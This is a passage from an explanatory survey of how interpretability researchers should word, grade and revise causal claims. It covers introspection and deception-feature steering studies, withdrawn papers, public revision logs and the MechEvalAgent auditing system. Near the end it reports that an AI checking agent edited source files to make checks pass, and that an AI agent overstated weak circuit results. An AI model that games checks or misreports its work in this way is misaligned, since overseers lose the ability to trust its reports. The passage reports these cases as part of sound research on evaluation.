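*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, again found moderate detection rates and no false positives. Models did best when they used the assistant persona acquired in later training. Singh and colleagues report that this work identified a distributed circuit for detecting anomalies in Gemma 3 27B. Adding a learned vector raised detection reports by about 75% on new concepts while leaving most of the underlying computation intact, so a low detection rate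 may partly reflect a model's reluctance to say "yes". The circuit is better evidence of an internal signal than the answers alone, but Singh and colleagues note that it could still be ordinary anomaly detection.

### Deception features and reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied when models claim to have experiences. They told seven models to focus on "any focus itself" and then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of them almost never reported one after writing about Roman history, after generating ideas about consciousness, or with no earlier prompt. The seventh, Claude Opus 4, reported an experience in 82% of trials after the history task and in all trials with no earlier prompt.

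The causal claim comes from a separate experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. In each trial, after the same "focus" prompt, Berg and colleagues suppressed or amplified two to four SAE features whose labels mentioned deception or roleplay and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" Suppression produced claims of consciousness in 96% of 50 trials, compared with 16% of 50 for amplification. They argue that if such claims were just roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should have made the claims more common.

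They reported three further tests:

- **Other prompts.** Neither kind of steering produced any claims of experience after the three control prompts.
- **Forbidden topics.** Steering made little difference to answers about violence, sex and other topics that models learn to avoid. This is evidence against the explanation that suppression weakens all such training.
- **TruthfulQA.** On this test of common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may affect honesty in general.

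The first test is weaker than it looks because the model may start so close to a certain "no" that even a large shift leaves the answer unchanged, as in the example of the two logit differences. The TruthfulQA comparison doesn't include the unsteered score, so it doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification damaged it. The main text also doesn't describe steering with random features of similar activity, or asking an unrelated question, such as whether the model has hands, that should get a "no" after the "focus" prompt.

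Even if the effect is specific to these features, their labels may not explain it. One is labelled "instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", so it may affect how the model talks about being an AI without having much to do with honesty. The steering result is evidence that editing this group of features changes Llama's answer after one kind of prompt, but it doesn't establish that the model's denials are deceptive or that its claims are accurate. Berg and colleagues don't claim that current models are conscious, and their employer, AE Studio, says on its project page that the reports could reflect simulation or mimicry of training data.

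No independent test of the deception-feature result seems to have been published. The closest work is *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses the result. It used about 130 questions on subjective experience to test Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, then checked the answers with classifiers trained on the models' activations. Its negative conclusion is about whether models truthfully report being sentient, not whether the deception features control Llama's answers.

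### What each claim now covers

| Claim | Models tested | Current support |
|---|---|---|
| Models report injections and rarely give false alarms | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Gemma 3 27B | Supported at some layers and strengths, and with some prompts |
| Models name the concept because they recognise it | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | Not established; steering may supply the word, especially in Qwen |
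| Detection involves a separate process that monitors the model's own computation | The models in the first row | Not established |
| Models predict labels based on their activations by monitoring those activations | Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B | Not established; the input may be enough |
| Suppressing "deception" features makes claims of experience more common than amplifying them | Llama 3.3 70B, after the "focus" prompt | Supported by one team's experiment |

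Outside researchers can't inject vectors into Claude, so only Anthropic can repeat Lindsey's experiment on it with the questions about hands or another model, or with the text-manipulation trials. Until it does, the results from open models are a reason to doubt the broader reading of Lindsey's 20%, but they can't show how much of that figure would remain in those tests.

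## What may a researcher still say after a control fails?

Most failed controls weaken the support a measurement gives to an explanation, but they don't invalidate the measurement or show that the explanation is false. The open-model experiments had this effect on Lindsey's claim. What a researcher can still say depends on which control failed.

| Outcome | What the researcher can still say | What the outcome doesn't show |
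|---|---|---|
| The specificity control matches the target effect | The intervention changes the output. It is not established that the named content is responsible. | That the component lacks this content |
| The effect reverses under an equally valid method | The effect has one sign under one method and the opposite sign under the other. | That either measurement is wrong |
| The positive control fails | The procedure missed an effect known to exist, so finding nothing elsewhere is uninformative. | That the target has no effect |
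| A replication on another model fails | The claim applies to the original model, as far as the original evidence supports it. | That the original result was a mistake |
| The researcher finds an implementation error | Nothing that depends on the faulty code, until a rerun. | That the corrected result will be different |

### Why a failed control seldom refutes a claim

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh counts a positive result as evidence for a causal claim only if it passes its specificity control, the target and control edits are similar in size, and the experiment varied the thing the claim names. A failure supports only the conclusion "not established", and only for the intervention, site, strength and output measure tested. The model may still use the variable through another subspace, a nonlinear code, or untested components.

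Some simple probability shows why failures and passes carry different weight. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a head carries the repeated name. If it does, the effect is weak, and the experiment has only a 40% chance of showing a larger effect than the control. If it doesn't, that chance is 5%. After a failure, the probability that the head carries the name is

0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

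The failure has lowered the probability that the effect is real only from 50% to 39%. If the experiment had been 95% likely to detect a real effect, the same failure would have lowered that probability to 5%.

A pass in the weaker experiment would raise the probability to 89% if only chance could produce a false pass. If the target edit is also larger than the control edit, a false pass may be 20% likely, and the probability after a pass is only 67%. Eftekharizadeh therefore also asks for edits of similar size.

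Eftekharizadeh wrote the rule for weak signals. After a failure in a much more sensitive experiment, "not established" is still true but understates the evidence against the claim. Researchers should also report the smallest effect their experiment could have detected.

A failed control also limits what the researcher can do next. Eftekharizadeh revised methods on development data but ran each final version on the test data only once, so that a pass couldn't come from repeated attempts. Eftekharizadeh also rules out repeatedly strengthening an intervention to force a change in the model's text.

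Success on one measure also doesn't make up for failure on another. Eftekharizadeh measured both the next-token probabilities and the model's written explanation. An intervention can shift the probabilities without changing the most likely token at any step, in which case the text stays the same. A researcher therefore can't infer from unchanged text that nothing changed inside the model, or from a clear effect on the probabilities that the text changed.

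### What it takes to call a claim false

Some claims are much easier to refute than others. A single reasonable ablation that breaks a circuit refutes the claim that the circuit is sufficient under any reasonable ablation. But any number of interventions could fail without refuting the claim that the model uses the cue somewhere when it explains its answer, because the model could be using it somewhere researchers haven't tested.

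To refute most claims between these extremes, researchers need a prediction about the size of the effect. Suppose a claim implies that patching a head gives a recovery at least 0.20 higher than the control's, but the measured difference is 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.05. If a positive control shows that the procedure can detect a difference of 0.20, the researcher can call the claim false for that head, those prompts and that method. If the interval had run from −0.15 to 0.25, the researcher could say only that the claim was not established. Both intervals include zero, so reporting only "no significant effect" would hide the difference between them. Quirke's 32 unsuccessful steering trials gave the stronger kind of result, because they ruled out a large effect.

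A hypothesis about a whole circuit makes many predictions at once. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a strict way to test them, called causal scrubbing, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The method aims to measure how well a hypothesis about the information in every part of a model accounts for a behaviour.

The method uses a hypothesis about what an activation represents to work out which replacements shouldn't matter. Suppose a researcher thinks that a head's output records only whether the repeated name came first or second. Its activation should then be interchangeable with one from any other sentence where the repeated name has the same position, even if all the names are different. The researcher makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, throughout the network, and checks whether the model behaves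 the same way. If the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.0, at least one activation carried something important that the hypothesis left out.

When a control fails, the hypothesis is false as a complete account, although parts of it may be right. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes how the team used the method to refine its account of induction in a small language model and to study a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

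Passing the test is weaker evidence. One bad replacement may raise the logit difference while another lowers it, so the errors cancel. A vague hypothesis can also pass trivially. If the hypothesis is that every activation depends on every detail of the input, the only permitted replacement comes from the same input, and nothing changes. A researcher should therefore report how specific the hypothesis was as well as its score. The method also requires the researcher to say what every part of the model contributes before testing any of it.

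### Rewriting the sentence

The overstated sentences below are invented, but most of the revisions use results from cases described earlier.

| Outcome | Overstated | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| The control matches the target | "This head stores the addition operation." | "Copying this head's activation from an addition prompt made the addition answer more likely in Qwen2.5-7B, but a control activation did so slightly more. It is not established that the head stores the operation." |
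| The effect reverses | "This direction makes Llama-2 less sycophantic." | "At the strengths tested, this direction lowered Llama-2's sycophancy score on multiple-choice questions but raised the sycophancy of its free-form answers." |
| The positive control fails | "No small group of components carries the cue's effect." | "Scored over the whole output, the method couldn't isolate a known, large effect of the cue. Its failure to isolate a smaller effect is therefore uninformative." |
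| The replication fails | "Language models have heads that specialise in copying." | "In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed a test of whether they matter specifically for copying. In GPT-2 small, heads selected in the same way did not." |
| The code was wrong | "These five heads matter most for copying." | "The authors withdraw their list of heads because the code did not remove individual heads. The corrected ablation gives a different list." |

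Sometimes a reversal has an explanation, such as compensation by backup heads, that lets the researcher say more. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison, so it would have been a mistake to accept one and reject the other.

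A failed replication may also have tested a different claim. If one team shows that certain heads matter and another tests whether those heads follow a particular algorithm, a negative result from the second team doesn't contradict the first team's finding. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* attributes some apparent contradictions to this mismatch, because researchers often describe a result about components as if it were a result about an algorithm.

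Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by deciding in advance what they should find in a new model. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that they register a prediction before generating the test data, check it blind on models they haven't used, and only then intervene.

### Matching the verb to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues base their advice about wording on Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three levels. Observations show which things occur together, interventions show what happens when someone changes one of them, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next level up.

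If changing the activations at a layer changes how often a model refuses, a researcher can say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. They can't yet say that they have found "the refusal mechanism", or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). They could also ask a counterfactual question, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded, but the answer may not apply to any other prompt.

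Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for some claims. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit, and if the model always picks the most likely token, the edit is the only difference between the runs. Counterfactuals about meaning are much harder to verify. For example, testing whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful requires an edit that changes only that recognition, and nobody knows which edit would do that.

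After a specificity control fails, a researcher can still say "this edit changes the output", but "the name carried by this head changes the output" is in doubt. Pearl's levels don't fully explain this difference, because both claims are about interventions. Joshi and colleagues' concept of an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart, explains it better. When the control matches the target, "this head carries the name" and "any activation pasted here disturbs the output" are still in the same class. A new kind of intervention may separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same.

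Mechanistic Validity, the website that graded the IOI circuit, gives similar advice in *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*. After a single search, researchers should write "a circuit faithful to this behaviour under this procedure" rather than "the circuit". They should name the ablation and the prompts whenever they report a faithfulness score, and limit their claims to the models they tested.

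The same page distinguishes between whether a component belongs to a circuit and what it does there. Ablation can show that a head belongs in the IOI circuit, but calling it a "Name Mover" also describes what it does, and that claim needs separate evidence. Wang and colleagues provided some. Without it, the label would have been only a hypothesis.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state what must be true for an experiment to support its causal conclusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, they borrow this idea from econometrics. An economist who uses a lottery to study the effect of a school, for example, assumes that the lottery affects pupils only by deciding which school they attend.

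For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions. The chosen components include every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant one (the possibility at the centre of the subspace dispute), and the output measure reflects the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score doesn't test the first two. They ask for five disclosures:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports only an association.
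2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Researchers can't test some of these assumptions. Even GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of attention heads, which rules out an exhaustive search for missing pathways. For the fourth disclosure, the researcher can instead describe a finding that would count against the assumption. Readers can then see what the claim depends on, but the description doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

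Lin and Liu respond to three other objections. People who see interpretability as engineering can avoid the requirements by not making causal claims. Others think formal standards are premature, and Lin and Liu reply that they ask only for assumptions the experiments already need. They also accept that authors might copy standard text without thinking, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests.

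Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that disclosure is rare. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. None had what they counted as a full falsifiability test. Three had a partial analysis of how the results might change, and seven had no such analysis. They judged that five papers used a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without separately stating the assumptions.

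These counts are rough because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them all. The field has never had a convention of writing a dedicated section, so it is unsurprising that they found none. The six papers with a partial discussion are more informative.

Some of their descriptions of the papers are wrong or doubtful:

- They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26. They also fault the paper, published at ICLR 2023, for not engaging with an objection that appeared later.
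- They record no falsifiability test for the same paper. But its worst-case search for gaps in the circuit was such a test, and the circuit failed it.
- They say that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only thing driving the effect. Makelov and colleagues were warning readers against that kind of inference.

These mistakes don't undermine the argument for disclosure, but the second directly affects one of the counts.

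The larger audit, which covered 30 papers, has a different weakness, because its two coders worked only from each paper's title, abstract and publication details. They found no section on identification assumptions in any paper, but titles and abstracts would rarely show one. The coders gave the same rating for disclosure on only 17 of the 30 papers. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The number of papers that used a performance measure in place of stated assumptions was 19 under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a more permissive one. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and say that neither audit estimates how common the problem is across the field.

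Interpretability is not the only area of AI with disputes like this. Post-training researchers have faced reports that some apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data, and they carried on working without declaring a crisis. A researcher can reasonably cite this to someone who wants to dismiss all of interpretability because of such audits, but it doesn't support an individual claim that has failed its control.

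### Looking at the results more than once

A result can also look convincing because of when the researcher stopped collecting data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. If there is no effect, a researcher who checks the results at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, will still report one about 14% of the time.

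In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee describes intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The researcher first states which prompts, interventions and score the claim is about. For scores between 0 and 1 and a planned sample of n runs, a simple interval extends this far on each side of the average:

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the permitted error rate. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, the interval extends 0.043 on each side. To allow for repeated checks of the results, Asiaee divides δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). After 1,000 runs, the interval then extends 0.095 on each side.

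The wider interval means that experiments need more runs. Getting within 0.05 takes 738 runs if the sample size is fixed in advance, and about 4,170 if researchers can check the results as often as they like. In Asiaee's experiments, which included IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, a more complicated method that adapts to the spread of the scores reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30.

Asiaee's framework also lets researchers look for failures without distorting the average. Suppose a circuit agrees with the full model on 90% of easy prompts but only 40% of hard ones, and hard prompts make up 10% of the population that the claim is about. The true rate of agreement is 85%. If a researcher notices the failures and draws 55% of the sample from hard prompts, the unweighted average would be 62.5%. Weighting each result by its prompt type's share of the population divided by its share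 of the sample brings the estimate back to 85%.

These intervals account only for sampling error, not for whether a researcher has measured the right thing. The method needs scores with fixed limits, so Asiaee sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, which could hide a problem. Suppose a patch gives a recovery of 0.5 on 60 prompts and −0.6 on 40. The ordinary average is 0.06, but the clipped average is 0.30, and a narrow interval around 0.30 would look like strong support. Researchers who expect effects in both directions should set wider limits, although this will also widen the interval.

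### Grading the claim

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* combines many of these requirements into five grades: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated, and validated within a stated scope. The pages that define the grades list no author, so readers have to judge the grades only by the reasoning given there.

A claim is "causally suggestive" if ablating the component changes the behaviour more than ablating a random control of the same size. It is "mechanistically supported" if there is also evidence of sufficiency and specificity, and the result holds across different prompts, ablation methods or random seeds. Triangulation requires support from methods that rely on different assumptions. Strong evidence of one kind can't make up for missing evidence of another, and new results can lower a claim's grade.

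Each verdict also states the claim's strongest and weakest evidence, what it needs next, and its scope. For Huang's five copying heads in GPT-2 small, a verdict might read:

- **Verdict:** causally suggestive.
- **Strongest evidence:** removing the heads did more damage to copying than any of 1,000 matched random replacements.
- **Weakest evidence:** after subtracting the damage to arithmetic, 27% of random sets did at least as well.
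- **Needed next:** a test that separates copying from general importance.
- **Scope:** one copying task in GPT-2 small.

A grade needs to come with the exact claim it applies to. On the site, for example, induction heads have the grade "mechanistically supported", which is reasonable for the claim that they copy earlier patterns but not for the claim that they explain most in-context learning.

The site also has two verdicts outside the scale. One is "underdetermined", for claims where the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The researcher should then name those explanations and an experiment that would distinguish between them. This verdict is often right when a specificity control matches the target effect.

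"Disconfirmed" is supposed to mean that there is evidence against a claim, rather than too little evidence for it. But Mechanistic Validity also uses the word when a result disappears under a better method. That shows the original evidence was an artifact, though the claim may still be true. "Not established" would be more accurate, unless the better method was sensitive enough to detect the effect if it existed.

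Few research teams would have the resources to take every claim through all five grades, since the higher ones require several methods and new prompts or additional models. The site says that most studies of one task in one model should expect to reach one of the two grades above "proposed", and that such results are still worth publishing.

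## Where are revisions recorded, and what should an entry contain?

A researcher who narrows or withdraws a claim has to tell the people who read the original. Preprint servers and publishers have formal ways to do this, but they mostly apply to whole papers. A failed control usually affects one claim, so some researchers keep public logs of individual claims.

### Versions, corrections and retractions

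Most interpretability papers first appear on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or without peer review. When authors post a replacement, arXiv gives it a new version number. A withdrawal also creates a new version, which readers see first. It has no PDF, and the reason appears in a Comments field. Earlier versions stay available in both cases. arXiv tells authors not to withdraw a paper just to update it, since they can post a replacement.

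Authors can also use the Comments field to describe how versions differ, according to arXiv's guidance page *Submission Version Availability*. This is optional, so readers may have to compare two versions to see that a claim was narrowed. For example, between versions of the same paper, Lederman and Mahowald dropped their claim that Qwen has "direct access" to its own state. Citing such a paper without a version number leaves readers unsure which claim the citation supports.

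A withdrawal doesn't by itself show that a result was wrong. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected over 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers and their comments, from the server's whole history up to September 2024. They sorted the reasons for withdrawal into ten categories, ranging from critical errors to policy violations.

The ACL Anthology, the Association for Computational Linguistics' archive of research papers, has finer categories. *Requesting Corrections* (2025) lists revisions, errata and retractions as separate procedures. Authors who revise a paper have to describe the change specifically. One sample description in *Requesting Corrections* mentions a new footnote clarifying how the authors calculated a baseline. A narrowed causal claim could have a similar note, such as "The abstract now limits the claim to GPT-2 small."

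Retraction is much more drastic. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) proposed that the Anthology print "WITHDRAWN" across every page of a retracted paper, strike out the title, authors and abstract on its web page, and stop supplying a citation entry. The Anthology's director wanted to publicize retractions without unduly punishing authors for their honesty. Even so, few authors would choose retraction when only one of a paper's several claims had failed a control.

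Critics have fewer options than authors, because they can't post a new version of someone else's paper. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* publishes its reviews, so readers can at least see the objections reviewers raised before acceptance. In 2025, researchers proposed that machine-learning conferences add a track for refutations and critiques, which would let critics publish peer-reviewed objections at the kind of venue that accepted the original paper.

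Research groups also announce changes outside these channels. In a March 2025 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. This revised the team's expectations of a method rather than correcting a particular claim about a model. Lindsey's introspection paper described its result more broadly on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site than in the version he posted in January 2026, so someone who has read only the Transformer Circuits version knows only the older claim.

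### A withdrawal with four words of explanation

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues tried to explain why language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. They posted the paper on arXiv on 17 May 2025 and withdrew it on 2 December. The only explanation in the withdrawal notice is "Need to be refined".

Wang, Yin and colleagues asked five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models tended to produce too many repetitions, and the excess grew rapidly with the number requested. The researchers proposed that induction heads dominate the output and crowd out the other heads, an effect they called "toxicity".

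To find the induction heads, they used activation patching on a task that required copying random tokens, then selected the 2% of heads with the highest recovery. In Qwen2.5-7B, this is about 16 of 784 heads. They then measured how much of the total patching effect came from these heads:

toxicity ratio = (sum of |recovery| over induction heads) / (sum of |recovery| over all heads)

The ratio rose sharply when the model was stuck repeating a token and stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions. Some of this difference follows from selecting heads that matter for copying, since repeating a token is a form of copying. A high ratio is evidence that these heads help the model repeat, but not that they make it repeat too much.

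The causal evidence came from a proposed fix. The researchers divided each induction head's output by ln(t + 2), where t is the position in the generated text, which reduces the output to about 40% of its normal strength at token 10 and 16% at token 500. They reported that Qwen2.5-7B then accurately followed requests for up to 512 repetitions. They tried other ways of weakening the same heads but didn't report weakening a matched set of different heads. Without that specificity control, they haven't established that the fix depends on induction heads.

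The paper has other problems that a reader can check:

- **The repetition counts.** In a table of results for the 512-repetition request, the preferred fix has a value of 118.9. The caption suggests that this is the number of target tokens the model generated. If so, the model stopped less than a quarter of the way through, which contradicts the claim that it followed the request accurately.
- **The proof.** The researchers tried to prove that toxicity makes entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, collapse. Their proof assumes that all tokens start out equally likely. With Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and a toxicity ratio of 0.65, it implies a fall of at least 0.65 × ln(152,000) ≈ 7.8 in one step. But they measured a starting entropy of only 4.8, and entropy can't fall below zero.
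- **The constant in the fix.** They reported that replacing the 2 in ln(t + 2) with 1 made the fix too weak, while replacing it with 10 made it too strong. By token 100, these two settings differ by less than 2%, so any large difference would have to come from the first few tokens.

We don't know whether any of these problems led to the withdrawal. The Mechanistic Validity website attributes the withdrawal to methodological concerns, but the notice doesn't mention any. Readers also can't tell whether the authors still stand by their observation that models overshoot, which doesn't depend on the theory about induction heads.

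A separate study posted on the forum LessWrong found what looks like the opposite effect. When its author removed induction heads from GPT-2 small, the model repeated itself more. No evidence links this study to the withdrawal, and the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Wang, Yin and colleagues | Forum study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to follow instructions | GPT-2 small, then GPT-2 medium |
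| Task | Repeat a token a requested number of times | Continue a prompt |
| Intervention | Weaken induction heads more as the text grows | Remove the top six induction heads |
| Comparison | Other ways of weakening the same heads | Removing random heads that aren't induction heads |
| Result | Less repetition | More repetition |

The forum study has the better control. Removing the induction heads raised its measure of local repetition by 0.31, while removing random heads lowered it by 0.02. But the random heads weren't matched to the induction heads on general importance, and losing important heads may make a small model repeat itself for reasons unrelated to induction. The author also restored the original activations and recovered 96.5% of the effect, but this adds little evidence because restoration mostly undoes an ablation by construction.

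Both results could be correct. GPT-2 small may need induction heads to use the earlier text, and without them it may produce mostly a few common words. Qwen had been told to copy a token, so weakening the heads that copy could reduce repetition. To test this, a researcher would need to run both tasks on one model with the same intervention and controls matched on importance. Until then, it is too broad to claim either that induction heads cause repetition or that they prevent it.

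### Logs that include the mistakes

Some researchers publish each claim they abandoned along with the reason. The examples here come from small projects, and LessWrong automatically rejected two of the posts, apparently under its rules on writing with language models. The examples are useful for their record-keeping, but they shouldn't count as evidence about how models work.

One rejected post, which the author drafted with Claude from notes and results, lists five headlines that the author had believed and then dropped.

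| Headline | What was wrong | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A model responds linearly to an injected vector (R² = 0.9997) | The measurement was linear by construction | No finding about the model |
| A degraded signal produces a threshold | The author had applied a cutoff to a smoothly rising signal | No finding about the model |
| The text changes suddenly while the activations change smoothly | Choosing the most likely token is also a cutoff | No finding about the model |
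| Injecting a concept works on 100% of prompts | At that strength, the model repeated one word and the scorer counted this as success | A rise from 1.7% to 86.7% over a narrower range of strengths |
| A new training method does worse than ordinary fine-tuning | The author had tuned the two methods unequally and compared them at different success rates | The comparison is still untested |

The first mistake is clear from the algebra. If a researcher adds αv to an activation h and measures the result along a direction u, the result is h·u + α(v·u), which is linear in α regardless of what the model has learned.

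The same author then tested whether copying activations could give a model a skill that it would normally have to read about in its prompt. One prompt described the skill and the other didn't, so their lengths differed. The code copied about 58 positions, but the prompts shared only about 33. The other 25 included a worked example and its answer. For one skill, the apparent success rate fell from 54.2% to 0.0% when the author copied only the matching positions.

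A positive control undermined the zero, which had looked like strong evidence that the skill wasn't stored at those positions. The control edit replaces "France" with "China" and should make the model name Beijing as the capital. It worked in all four trials when the author copied every layer, but this was uninformative because copying the final layer at the last position directly sets the next token. When the answer came a few tokens later, as it did in the skill test, the edit failed in all four trials.

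The procedure couldn't work because the important text came before the shared positions in the prompt. The model could still read "France" from the activations stored at those earlier positions, whatever the author copied at later ones. The author therefore withdrew the null result too, and now describes the original idea as untested. If the log had ended with the first correction, readers would have wrongly believed that the experiment had refuted the idea.

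The author advises writing down what a measurement would show if the idea were true and what it would show if the idea were false, and abandoning the measurement if the two are the same.

### Decisions made before the result

The other rejected post describes a decision rule fixed before the test. The claim was that Gemma 2 2B organises its knowledge of cities by country. The evidence came from attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the possible next tokens for a given prompt. In a single graph, "Sydney" and "Canberra" depended on nearly the same features, with a cosine similarity of 0.921. The average for six pairs of cities in the same country was also 0.921, compared with 0.029 for cities in different countries.

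The comparison was unfair because the author had taken the cities in different countries from different graphs. Two possible next tokens in the same graph share a prompt and much of the model's earlier computation, so they could look similar regardless of country.

On 18 March 2026, the author saved a table of possible outcomes in version control, which keeps a dated history of changes to files. The author would accept the claim if the average similarity across graphs was above 0.5, treat it as partially supported if the similarity was between 0.1 and 0.5, and drop it if the similarity was below 0.1. The result on 8 April was 0.019, so the author dropped the claim.

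Deciding the threshold in advance kept the author from reinterpreting a low score as encouraging. But the table referred to cities in the same country, while the test compared each city with itself in different prompts. If the measure can't detect that "Canberra" is the same city in two prompts, it is unlikely to detect that Canberra and Sydney are in the same country. The result therefore mainly shows that the measure doesn't work across graphs, and the author accepts that the model may still represent countries. A more direct control would have compared cities from different countries within one graph.

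A record published by the interpretability company Goodfire shows how to handle a comparison whose baseline may be broken. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared two ways of grouping small pieces of a network's weights into mechanisms. Coactivation groups pieces that matter on the same inputs, while Fisher cosine groups pieces with similar effects on the output. Mayner predicted that Fisher cosine would do better, and said in advance that the comparison would count only if coactivation, the baseline, passed a minimum test of its own.

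On 20 published models, coactivation passed its minimum test and scored 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match with the known mechanisms and 0 is chance. Fisher scored −0.012, which refuted the prediction. On a separate set of 27 artificial examples, Fisher scored 0.361 and coactivation scored −0.001. Mayner didn't count this as a win for Fisher because coactivation had failed its minimum test there.

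The plan also included a language model with 67 million parameters and required its training and test examples to come from different documents, but the data had no document labels. Mayner recorded that the original question had no verdict, then wrote a separate plan for an amended question before computing any test results. Coactivation again did better on the main measure. One planned comparison needed 256 matched pairs, but coactivation produced none, so the record has no result for that comparison. Without these entries, a reader could mistake the amended question for the original or assume that every planned test had produced a result.

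*Detection Is Not Enough*, a project page about Gemma 3 4B, is a running summary of narrower claims. The project began as a replication of work on "H-neurons", whose activity predicts hallucinations. The basic result replicated, with 38 neurons predicting hallucinations at 76.5% accuracy on new examples. Intervening on these neurons improved the model's score on one benchmark by 4.5 percentage points, while intervening on random neurons had little effect.

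One neuron's weight in the classifier was 1.65 times the next largest, which made it look central, but it failed all six independent checks. The classifier's training penalised the use of many neurons. With a weaker penalty, the classifier spread the signal over 219 neurons and reached 80.5% accuracy. The project now attributes the first neuron's large weight to the penalty.

A claim about jailbreaks also changed. Steering had seemed to increase the share of harmful answers, but the apparent increase came from cutting answers off after 256 tokens. The effect also depended on the grader. On the same outputs, the older grader gave an increase of 2.30 percentage points per unit of steering strength, while the newer one gave 0.46. The page keeps an older set of results from 8 April, marked as historical, so readers can see what the newer results replaced. The page's main weakness is that it uses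 internal labels such as "D7" and "v3", which make the revisions hard for an outsider to follow.

### Checking the claim against the code

A log depends on its author noticing the problem. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested whether an AI agent could find problems that the authors had missed. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Claude Code to inspect a project's plan, code, data and report. Separate agents check three things:

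- **Coherence.** Do the results support the conclusion, and does the code follow the plan?
- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and can an agent that hasn't seen the report get the same results?
- **Generalizability.** Does the finding hold for a new model, new data or a related task?

The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Human evaluators found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the evaluators had missed. Its agreement with the evaluators was above 80%, but this fell to about 45% on average in versions that couldn't run the code or could read only the report.

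Several of the problems involved causal claims. An AI agent replicating the IOI circuit concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had a faithfulness of −4.2% and so favoured the wrong name. In a project on unanswerable questions, the specificity control failed because ablating the claimed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, but the report still called the circuit important.

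In another project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, while the replication got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Leaving this out was a mistake even though the replication got a higher correlation, because a reader would have assumed that 0.66 described the whole dataset.

These results don't show how often published interpretability claims are wrong, because most of the projects came from AI agents and many failures were practical problems such as missing packages. A check had to pass in all three runs to count as passed, which raises the number of failures. The human evaluators were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one evaluator. In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access and monitored changes. Bai and colleagues see the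 system as an aid to human reviewers, who found 20 problems that it missed.

### Publishing the replication with the paper

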